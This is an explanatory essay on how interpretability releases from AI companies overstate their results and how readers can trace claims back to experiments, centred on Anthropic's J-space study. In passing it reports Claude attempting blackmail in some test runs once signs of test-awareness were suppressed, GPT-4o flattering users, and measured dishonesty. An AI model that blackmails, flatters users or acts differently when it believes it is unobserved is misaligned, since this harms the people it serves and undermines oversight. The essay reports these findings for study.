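# Overclaiming in Companies' Interpretability Releases, and How Readers Can Judge the Claims

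## What companies publish about the insides of their models, and what counts as an overclaim

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Engineers build one by running a training procedure that tunes billions of numbers in a network until it predicts text well, rather than by writing its rules. The trained network can answer questions and write code, but its makers cannot tell from the numbers why it gives one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the study of why. In its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse engineer the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the goal as a complete specification of what a network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, which is a sketch of a program in near-ordinary language.

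Much interpretability research comes from the companies that build the models. They describe it in technical papers and also in short posts, videos, essays and interviews, which reach far more people and in which companies sometimes claim more than their experiments support. An outsider can judge a release (everything a company publishes about one result) if they know a few technical terms, roughly who checks what before publication, and what an overclaim is.

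### The basic methods

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which is a good example for explaining most of the terms used here. A model splits this text into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually thousands. These numbers are called activations. The list for "Dallas" at a middle layer might begin 0.8, −1.3, 0.02, and a person can't tell what these numbers mean just by reading them.

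A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher collects activations from 2,000 sentences, half about places in Texas and half about places in California, trains a classifier on 1,600 of them and tests it on the other 400. A score of 95% would show that the activations contain information about which state a sentence is about, in a form that a simple classifier can pick up, but it would not show whether the model uses that information.

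A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers link to a concept. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei also mentions a subtler one for genres of music that express discontent. The link is an interpretation, because researchers look at the texts on which the pattern is strongest and give it a name that seems to fit.

Researchers find features in bulk with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Anthropic extracted more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet this way, and Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a short exchange in which a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly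 answers 95 (the correct answer is 88). The team studied this exchange with two SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model (its parameters are public). The strongest features from an ordinary SAE, which works on one token at a time, were for things like digits and arithmetic statements. A version that the team had trained on the average over a whole turn of conversation gave a feature related to wrong answers in number puzzles.

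Probes and SAEs only observe activations. Other methods change the activations and record what happens to the output. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations. When Anthropic amplified the bridge feature, the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In ablation, researchers remove something. They might delete a "Texas" feature while the model processes the Dallas question, then check whether it can still answer "Austin". In patching, they replace an activation with one from another run. For example, they run the model on the Dallas question and on the same question about Oakland, then copy an activation from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the copied activation affects which state's capital the model gives.

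A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers say carries out a task. In Amodei's account of the Dallas question, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Such claims need evidence from interventions, since a probe's score measures only an association. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder ranks claims about interventions above claims about associations.

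### Who publishes, and in what layers

Anthropic publishes its long technical papers on a separate website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and shorter accounts on its company site, where the interpretability team has 35 posts. The two differ considerably in style. Anthropic introduces one study to general readers by saying that models like Claude "talk in words but think in numbers". On the technical site, it also posts preliminary notes called *Circuits Updates*. The second paragraph of these notes asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper", a request Anthropic repeated in October 2026. Citing such a note as an established finding ignores that warning.

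Google DeepMind's team posts much of its work on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, including *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced the team's turn away from ambitious reverse engineering. OpenAI publishes on its own site and has begun to allow outside assessments. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations that will examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. One is Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that publishes research essays and partnership announcements, and whose staff give interviews. This material can be more candid than one would expect of marketing. On the podcast Latent Space, for example, Goodfire guests discussed why classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes beat SAE features at practical tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

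A single large release can include many kinds of material. In July 2026 Anthropic reported finding a "J-space" in Claude, a set of internal representations in the middle layers that the model can report on and use in reasoning. The name comes from the Jacobian, the mathematical tool behind the method. Anthropic described its post as a short summary of a much longer paper, and also released code, an interactive demonstration on open-weight models, and commentaries from invited experts. The summary post uses phrases such as "how Claude's mind works" and "a privileged mental workspace". Anthropic also released a video and wrote on X that Claude performs reasoning steps silently "in its head". Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) noted that the word "conscious" occurs over 200 times in the paper, though the company stops short of calling its models conscious.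 The headline writer chose the word "ponder", but it is close in meaning to Anthropic's own "mental workspace".

Few of these kinds of publication get outside review. Normally only the company's own editors check videos, social posts and executives' essays. Papers on the Transformer Circuits Thread are not refereed by a journal, though some get outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchange with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026, while the J-space report was still changing, partly in response to their queries. Both are neuroscientists known for work on the theory that the report borrows, so this was expert criticism. But Anthropic chose the critics, and they had no power to hold the report back. Company researchers also submit work to journals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*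 (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey with contributors from Google DeepMind, Goodfire and several universities, went through open peer review. But such a review does not cover a summary post or video about the paper, so a reader who sees "published in a journal" in a news story should check whether the claim comes from the text that the referees read.

### Overclaims and their neighbours

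An overclaim is a statement stronger than the evidence offered for it, whatever the author intended. Calibration means matching confidence in a claim to the strength of its evidence.

The turn-averaged SAE in Anthropic's June notes illustrates the line between a supported claim and an overclaim. The team had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge the method in two ways. When asked to pick out the right turn among ten from its features alone, the judge succeeded 74% of the time with the new features and 95% with the ordinary ones. When asked which set of features described a turn more completely, it preferred the new ones 77% of the time. Anthropic published both results and concluded that the new features capture more of a conversation's high-level character. The results support roughly that conclusion, but only for one seven-billion-parameter model and with an AI as judge.

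If a summary post had announced that the method "reveals what a model is really up to", that would be an overclaim, even though every figure behind it was correct. If a bug had scrambled the judge's answers, the 77% would be an error, however carefully it was worded. It would be fraud only if someone had knowingly invented or altered the figure. The definition of an overclaim leaves out intention because readers can identify one by comparing the sentence with the experiment, without establishing what anyone knew, as they would have to do to prove fraud. Calling a statement an overclaim is therefore not an accusation of dishonesty, and people who use the word that way usually can't support the accusation.

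Other people can also add the exaggeration, and a recent case shows how hard it can be to divide the responsibility. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay on whether single neurons (a network's basic computing units) have intelligible jobs. Cammarata calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Its most striking figure, that 99–100% of neurons are easy to interpret, applies to the last layer of one image-recognition network, InceptionV1, after Cammarata had changed its architecture and retrained it. In preliminary audits of a modern language model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on what counts as a single job. In 2023, an earlier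 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, using older tools and an older model.

The Chinese technology site Leiphone turned this into the headline *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), which says, in translation, that AI is not a black box and 99% of its neurons are clearly visible. The headline applies a figure for an image network to AI in general. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, credited the essay with the argument that "we can precisely map" how models think, even though Cammarata himself warned about the percentages. By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reported at the outset that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the conclusion.

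Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took the claims too far, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), newsroomamerica.com's digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting. In the same digest, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. The "99% of AI" version came from the press. But the author is responsible for the essay's title, which states its claim as fact, and for its subtitle, which says "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters" when the detailed evidence for the largest models was still to come in a companion paper. Those are overclaims even if the essay's thesis is a working hypothesis.

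Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a sound result because a company published it. Someone who dismisses the turn-averaged SAE as Anthropic marketing is miscalibrated, as is someone who thinks it reads minds, and overlooks that Anthropic itself reported the test on which the method did worse. A company's name on a paper is a reason to examine the experiment, but readers can't infer the result from it.

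### Who is reading, and what hangs on it

Interpretability releases have readers with money and power. Goodfire has announced a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic on medical AI models. Investors valued the start-up at $1.25 billion when it raised $150 million in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). By November, OpenAI had explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during those talks, the same outlet reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026). Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire. OpenAI lists Goodfire among its outside assessors. Given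 these ties, the word "outside" needs some care, though OpenAI's rules for these assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Potential recruits and lawmakers also read this material. Besides its argument about safety, Amodei's essay contains a plan to use interpretability for commercial advantage, an invitation to apply for jobs, and recommendations to governments.

Companies have substantial safety reasons to publish interpretability results. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading a model's text may catch less than it used to and inspecting activations becomes more urgent. Lindsey also says his team increasingly has to communicate publicly about the causes of misbehaviour. A company that believed all this would want its results widely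 known even if it had nothing to sell. Outside readers cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest shaped a given sentence, and there is little point in guessing. Either way, a strong claim can be worth a lot to the company that publishes it, which is enough reason to check it.

### The case against the whole field, and a reply

Some critics think such checking is mostly wasted effort because the research programme itself is mistaken. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that a model's abilities are stored in terabytes of numbers and that no explanation short enough for a person to understand could preserve them, least of all the rare cases where the danger lies. They also cite past disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers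 of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts. A months-long study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla found components for one task, but they did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and would rather study patterns across many neurons at once, an approach that Hendrycks helped to develop. These failures are a good reason to expect problems with a new method. The argument about compression counts against promises of a complete explanation, but it hardly weakens a modest claim, such as that one patch turns "Austin" into "Sacramento".

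*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, responds to several kinds of sceptic. Potts, who works at Stanford University, points out that neural networks are deterministic systems built by people, which ought to make them easier to understand than living cells. He also lists cases where analysing a network's insides led to better designs. He largely concedes the sceptics' case on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to excess, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it through training and prompts; as far as is publicly known, analysis of its circuits or activations played no part. Potts advises readers to judge individual claims rather than dismiss entire areas. He did this himself a year later when he judged Cammarata's essay to be little more than a hunch,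 as quoted in newsroomamerica.com's digest.

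## Tracing a claim from the headline back to the experiment

To judge an individual claim, as Potts advises, a reader first has to find the experiment it rests on. The reader can copy the claim from the headline word for word, find the sentence it came from in the company's summary post, then find the experiment behind that sentence in the paper and read what the researchers wrote about its limits. At each stage, the reader can write down what changed, such as a dropped number, a "some" that became "all", or an omitted condition.

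Anthropic's J-space release of July 2026 is good practice material. Forrest and Caravello discuss the research in a law firm's podcast titled *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?* The nearest sentence in Anthropic's summary post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), is weaker. It says that the J-space appears to support the functions associated with "conscious access", and that philosophers dispute whether those functions imply any experience. The paper itself, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), says that such functions may or may not be necessary for experience, which leaves open whether they are a precondition for it. The podcast's title isn't an overclaim, because it is phrased as a question, but a listener who remembers only the word "precondition" is left with an idea that the researchers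 did not endorse.

### The theory and the lens

Global workspace theory tries to explain why people can talk about some of what their brains do and not about the rest. Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and Dehaene and Naccache later worked with Jean-Pierre Changeux to develop a version based on neurons. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems, such as those for vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely independently. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all these systems can read. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, brain activity either dies away or abruptly spreads widely and sustains itself, which neuroscientists call ignition.

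The word "conscious" has two meanings in this debate. A state is access-conscious if the system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Anthropic's claims concern access consciousness.

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the part of Claude's activations that corresponds to things the model could say. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They run the model on a text and pick one token at one layer. Then they calculate how much each number in the final layer, at that token and at every later one, would change if they nudged each number at the chosen layer slightly. Mathematicians call the resulting grid of rates a Jacobian matrix. The researchers average these grids over many token positions and a thousand short texts, which gives one matrix J for each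 layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h stands for the list of activations. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to one text and keeps the general tendency. To read a particular activation, they multiply it by J, rescale the result and apply W, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

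The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation, on average, makes the model likelier to produce now or later.

The same mathematics gives each token a direction in the activations, and the researchers can swap an activation's values along two of these directions. Suppose an activation measures 3.0 along the "soccer" direction and 0.2 along the "rugby" direction. After a swap, it measures 0.2 along "soccer" and 3.0 along "rugby", and the rest of it stays the same. Most of the headline experiments are swaps of this kind.

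The "J-space" is a set of mixtures of word directions, although its name misleadingly suggests a compartment inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues count only mixtures of a few directions, typically up to 25, and they call that limit somewhat arbitrary. They need a limit because all the word directions together usually span the entire range of possible activations, so any activation is some mixture of them. Measured this way, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The lens can also show only single tokens, so the idea of blackmail appears as "black" and a reader has to guess the rest.

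### Four experiments and how Anthropic described them

In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Anthropic concludes in the post that the answer is "genuinely read out of the J-space".

The paper's evidence extends well beyond one sport. Across fourteen categories, a swap moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The paper also derives a direction for each concept by a different method and splits it in two. The J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, put the new word in the top five 59% of the time, while the remainder did so 5% of the time. These results strongly support Anthropic's conclusion. But the model usually doesn't say a word ranked fifth, so 88% is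 not the rate at which Claude changed its answer.

In Anthropic's post, researchers asked a model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, made the same France-to-China swap each time, and got "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". The post presents this as evidence that one representation can serve many tasks. In the paper, such swaps put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Success varied widely by subject, with 42 of 48 trials working for countries, none of 48 for numbers, and 34 of 96 for months and animals combined. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101 of 192.

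The post's example therefore comes from by far the most successful category, and the post doesn't mention the others. Gurnee and colleagues do discuss the failures. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. For numbers, they suggest that the model may calculate outside the J-space, or that its working representation of a small number may not line up with the token for it. Either explanation would limit the claim about flexible use. An accurate summary would be that a single swap redirects the model's answers to several kinds of question about countries, but works much less reliably in other categories.

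A related experiment tested reasoning with an unspoken step. The model answers "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When "spider" is swapped for "ant" in the model's internal representation, it answers "6". On 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A further experiment swapped the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" direction simply contains a bit of "8". Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network, by about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

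In the Spanish experiment, the researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. It still wrote in Spanish when it only had to continue the passage. Anthropic's post describes these results accurately but leaves out that the experiment used eight passages. The small number matters less than it would for a subtle effect, because the effect was nearly total on those eight. But eight passages are too few to establish how all of a model's skills divide up.

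The post omits a companion experiment from the paper that is at least as convincing. A model that continues text with lines of fixed width has to keep track of each line's length. On eleven passages, the model broke lines in the right place while the lens showed essentially no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked about the length. In one case the model answered "46", and after the researchers swapped the forties for the sixties, it answered "65". The same swap did not change its line breaks.

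### "Lost its higher-order cognitive functions"

The strongest wording in the post concerns an ablation. Anthropic writes in its list of findings that when researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it interacted normally but "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Later, the post describes the experiment as "deleting the J-space entirely", though the same sentence adds that this meant removing its most active contents.

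In the paper, the researchers removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active word directions at each token, across a band of layers. They left out the directions for words the model was about to say, so that the intervention would not simply stop the model from saying them. They estimate that about 25 directions are active at a typical token. The word "entirely" is therefore wrong, because they suppressed only the strongest ten, and only in some layers.

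They then tested the model on fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected five: multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment and judging grammar. On seven others, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 performed much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. These were two-step reasoning, analogies, summaries, translation, a simple cipher, sonnets and trivia questions. The last two tasks used the same mathematics problems, with and without written working, and the ablation did much less damage when the model could write out its steps.

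Two-step reasoning fell to near zero, as Anthropic reports in the body of the post. But doing worse than a smaller model at summaries is only a decline, and a system that can still answer exam questions and work through mathematics in writing has not lost its higher-order functions in any ordinary sense. The trivia result also fits poorly with the post's claim that "recalling simple facts" does not involve the J-space. It doesn't strictly contradict the claim, because some trivia questions need more than simple recall, but the division between tasks that involve the J-space and tasks that don't is less clear in the paper than in the post.

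A version of the claim that matched the experiment might read: "When we suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, Claude still did well at classification and multiple choice, but got much worse at two-step reasoning, translation and writing."

The same procedure works on smaller claims, and it doesn't always show exaggeration:

| Anthropic's wording in the post | What Gurnee and colleagues report | What changed |
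|---|---|---|
| Told not to think of something, Claude "seems to notice when its control fails": "damn" and "failure" appear in the J-space | Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, against 17% and 30% before the model's training as an assistant. The instruction itself may cause them, whether or not control fails | The alternative explanation disappeared |
| Anthropic can now make "a meaningful distinction" between Claude's deliberate decisions and automatic ones | The researchers cannot predict which tasks will use the J-space, and suggest defining "automatic" as not needing it | An open question became an ability |
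| With signs of test-awareness removed, the model threatened blackmail "some of the time" | It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, against none of 180 before | The number is missing, but the wording fits |
| After a new kind of training, dishonest behaviour "went down" | Average dishonesty scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on one test and from 0.38 to 0.05 on another | The post is more modest than the figures |

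### What became of the disclaimers

Anthropic did not claim that Claude has feelings. Its post says near the top that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious the way people are or feels anything. The post discusses this at length near the end, and adds that it is unclear whether any experiment could settle the question.

In *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (IBM, 2026), Bergmann observes that both admirers and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious. Anthropic's actual claim, Bergmann writes, is that some patterns in Claude are analogous to one model of conscious thought. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer with a small reproduction on an open model, likewise says that the work neither demonstrates subjective experience nor rules it out.

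Even careful accounts can overstate how new a method is. Bergmann writes that previously nobody could make sense of a model's intermediate stages except those close to the output. But Gurnee and colleagues compare their lens with the older, simpler logit lens, which skips the Jacobian and applies the matrix W directly to the middle layers. They find that it captures much of the same structure, though less reliably and mainly in the later layers. They also cite earlier researchers who used the logit lens to read and alter the unspoken step in two-step questions. The new lens improves on an existing method, but readers can learn this only from the paper.

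Anthropic is still partly responsible for the misunderstanding. It opens the post with the reader's own consciously accessible thoughts and calls Claude's internals "reminiscent of our own minds". People remember that comparison, even though a disclaimer corrects the literal claim.

### What the invited experts accepted

Dehaene and Naccache accept most of the comparison. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research and see close parallels in how the J-space supports report, limits what enters it and broadcasts its contents widely. They have a stake in the result, which makes their theory look useful in a new field. That doesn't make them wrong, and some of their doubts led to new experiments.

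Dehaene and Naccache's main doubt was about ignition, the abrupt, all-or-none entry into the J-space. In their first draft, they objected that the researchers had not shown it and proposed a test with ambiguous inputs, which the paper now includes. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input for one country's name with that for another in varying proportions, using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled near one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge the new result in an added note but still head the passage with the statement that ignition remains to be fully demonstrated.

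They were also puzzled by the J-space's capacity, because 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items that human working memory holds. Further analysis suggested that many of the 25 words express the same idea. When given lists of unrelated words, the J-space held one or two at a given layer and about six across all layers. Reanalysis won't remove some other differences between Claude and humans. Claude has no body, no lasting memory of past conversations, and no loops within a single pass through the network like those that sustain the brain's workspace. Dehaene and Naccache nevertheless go further than Anthropic on experience, and expect the supposedly separate problem of phenomenal consciousness to dissolve once science has explained conscious access in enough detail.

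The most useful commentary for grading the claim is *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs* by Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and colleagues (2026), who distinguish three statements of increasing strength. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are specially available for report and reasoning, and they think Gurnee and colleagues' paper strongly supports this. The second is that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. They find the evidence for this suggestive but not convincing. The strongest is that the stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, which sends the same information to a set of separate specialised modules. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown such modules.

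Butlin and colleagues explain why the step from the weakest statement to the next is hard. The lens picks out directions by their effect on the model's output. Directions chosen that way will tend to have large effects inside the model too, even if each works through a separate route. Finding that they are all influential is therefore weak evidence that they belong to a single system.

They don't object to the name "global workspace", and they consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced. In the same commentary, they say they remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness in these models. Someone who accurately quoted only one of these views could still mislead readers about the commentary's position.

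### Objections to the data and objections to the words

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the result is largely built into the method. The researchers define the J-space by what the model is disposed to say, then treat the model's ability to report its contents as a sign of a workspace. Hoel also argues that a theory is unfalsifiable if it identifies consciousness with reportability and its tests also rely on reports, because the tests can never contradict the theory.

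This is a serious objection to using the J-space as a measure of consciousness, but it has less force against the experiments. Given the definition, it is unsurprising that a swap to "Rugby" makes the model say "Rugby", as Gurnee and colleagues concede. But the definition doesn't guarantee that a swap to "French" will make the model name Victor Hugo, let alone that the same swap will leave its Spanish prose unchanged. Hoel also attributes a stronger aim to Anthropic than the company stated. He describes the lens as a supposed way to track consciousness, on which Anthropic is building a case for conscious AI, but the researchers take no position on subjective experience in the paper.

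Hoel's other objections concern the data. Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into early "sensory" layers, a middle workspace and final "motor" layers that prepare the next word. Hoel points out that if the J-space is simply whatever the model could say, the final layers should count too. The researchers had already admitted in the paper that the boundary between the workspace and the motor layers was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they had no principled definition for it.

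Hoel then asks whether the three regions exist in other models. The paper's clearest picture of them comes from Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers note that the transitions are more gradual in some models and that their way of sampling layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are. An outsider who ran Anthropic's code on a range of open models found no such clean division, though Hoel warns that this was an early analysis and not an exact replication. Even so, the paper's title refers to "language models" in general, but its main experiments used only Claude models. Neel Nanda's invited commentary includes a replication of some of the findings on one open-weight model, which helps, but the title is still broader than the evidence.

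A commenter under Hoel's essay, who writes as an AI researcher, thinks the workspace vocabulary adds nothing. The commenter argues that any network that has to chain several steps together will store intermediate results in a form that many of its parts can reuse, and that this explains all the findings. Only ignition would be distinctive, the commenter says, and Anthropic cannot show it. The experiment with blended country names is at least an attempt to show it. Hoel replies that a model given an ambiguous input has to settle on one interpretation at some point, and that "ignition" is a grand name for this. He may be right about the name, but the experiment still measured a sharp switch.

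A reader can sort such objections by renaming the J-space "a set of reusable word directions" and checking which still apply. The complaints about unfalsifiable theories of consciousness, missing brain-like loops and the meaning of "ignition" mostly disappear, but the hand-drawn boundary, the failed swaps for numbers and the doubt about other models remain. On that basis, the experiments hold up fairly well for Claude. The vocabulary is harder to defend, because "workspace" implies a whole theory and the researchers tested only parts of it.

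### When a claim reaches policymakers

Overstated claims about interpretability reach lawmakers as well as podcast audiences. In 2023 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, the difficulty of knowing why a model gives the answers it does. No experiment then or since has supported that claim. Two years later, Amodei was still urging companies and governments to put more effort into the problem.

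Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, and people commenting on his criticism disagreed about whether interpretability researchers shared the blame for the investors' statement. There is a reasonable case that they did, because years of optimistic announcements make a word like "resolved" sound plausible to a legislator, and the companies that publish those announcements benefit from the impression. But a company cannot control what an investor tells a parliament, and it would be unfair to hold researchers responsible for a sentence they never wrote and would have rejected.

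Tracing a claim helps show who is responsible for exaggerating it. If the exaggeration first appears in the investor's submission, the investor is responsible. If a company's summary post already contains it, as with "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", the company is responsible for that sentence and for the predictable ways people will repeat it.

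## Matching the wording to the kind of evidence

Once readers have found the experiment behind a claim, they can check whether the claim's verb fits it. "We can predict refusals from layer 20" and "layer 20 makes the model refuse" sound alike, but they need different experiments to support them. Pearl's causal ladder sorts such claims into three rungs: associations, effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the rungs above it.

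### What each rung allows researchers to say

In the position paper *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain the ladder using refusal. Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round that training.

For a claim of association, researchers collect prompts, note which ones the model refuses, and record its activation h at some layer. If h helps to predict refusal, then

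p(refuse | h) ≠ p(refuse)

The probability of refusal given the activation differs from the overall probability, so the researchers can say that refusal is decodable from this layer. They can't say that the layer computes refusal, because the activation might only reflect that the prompt mentions explosives. An earlier layer could detect the mention and cause the refusal by another route.

For a claim about an intervention, they set the activation to a chosen value h′ and leave the rest of the computation alone. Pearl's notation for setting a value, as opposed to observing it, is "do":

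p(refuse | do(h = h′)) ≠ p(refuse)

Suppose the model refused 50 of 100 prompts before the change and 90 after it. The researchers can say the change increases refusals on prompts like these. They don't know whether the model has other mechanisms for refusal, or whether the change would stop a jailbreak nobody has tried.

The top rung concerns a single case, such as when the model has just answered a particular jailbreak and someone asks whether it would have refused if the activation had been h′. The average can't settle this, because the model still answered ten of the 100 prompts after the change, and this one could be among them. Researchers have to rerun this exact case with only the activation changed, and the answer applies only to that run. This is easier with a model than with a patient, whom a doctor can't treat twice from the same starting point, but researchers must still decide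 what to hold fixed, such as the random choices by which the model picks its words.

Joshi and colleagues also list the words that typically signal each rung. The table uses their rankings and adds the evidence a reader should look for.

| Wording | What a reader will take it to mean | Rung | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is decodable from", "predicts", "activates on" | The activations contain information about X | 1 | A probe or correlation that holds on new examples |
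| "affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" | Changing this changes the output | 2 | Steering, ablation or patching, with the size of the effect |
| "encodes", "represents", "computes" | The model itself uses this for X | 3 | An intervention, plus tests that the direction stands for X and not for something that usually accompanies X |
| "the circuit", "the mechanism" | This does the job and nothing else does | 3 | An intervention, plus a test that the behaviour fails without it and a search for alternatives |
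| "would have refused" | This particular run would have ended differently | 3 | A rerun of the same case with one thing changed |

The ranking of "encodes" is debatable. Many researchers use it informally to mean "is decodable from", and Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent about it. The codebook for their audit puts "encodes" on the top rung, but their checklist for other researchers lists it as an association. They also write in one passage that the problem with calling something "the mechanism" is that the experiment hasn't excluded other mechanisms, which is not strictly a mistake about rungs. A reader can leave the ranking open and look for an intervention. If there isn't one, "encodes" should be read as "is decodable from".

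### Two audits of the field's wording

In February 2026 Joshi and colleagues reported a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They gave each claim one rung for its method and another for its wording, and scored the difference:

gap = max(0, wording rung − method rung)

Reporting a probe result (rung 1) as "the model encodes grammatical number" (rung 3) gives a gap of 2. Reporting a patching result (rung 2) as "the circuit for grammatical number" (rung 3) gives a gap of 1. If the wording claims less than the method supports, the gap is 0.

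Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% were worded above their method, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. Most of these were one rung too high, and 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high. The rate was 53% both in abstracts, where authors are short of space, and elsewhere. It averaged 64% across the 16 papers that looked for circuits and 35% across the seven papers on applied or production systems. The applied papers mostly report how well something performs, so they have less use for words like "computes". With groups this small, the difference is only suggestive.

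These figures are less exact than they look. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and did the main coding, under human supervision. Seven models, including Opus, then classified the same claims again. Their agreement on the wording was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the 0.6 threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The models found a gap in between 34% and 66% of claims, and Opus found one in only 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt. That range is wider than the published confidence interval, which accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of coder.

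The coding rules were also strict, scoring a claim that a layer "may encode" something the same as a claim that it does. When Joshi and colleagues excused the 12 claims whose gap came only from a "the" or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%. "Roughly half" is a fair summary, and a more precise figure would overstate the evidence.

They warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable. They measured how far a reader could be misled by taking the words literally, not whether the result is true or what its authors meant. For example, they count one paper's claim to have "fully" reverse engineered an algorithm as inflated wording, though several groups have independently replicated the paper's findings.

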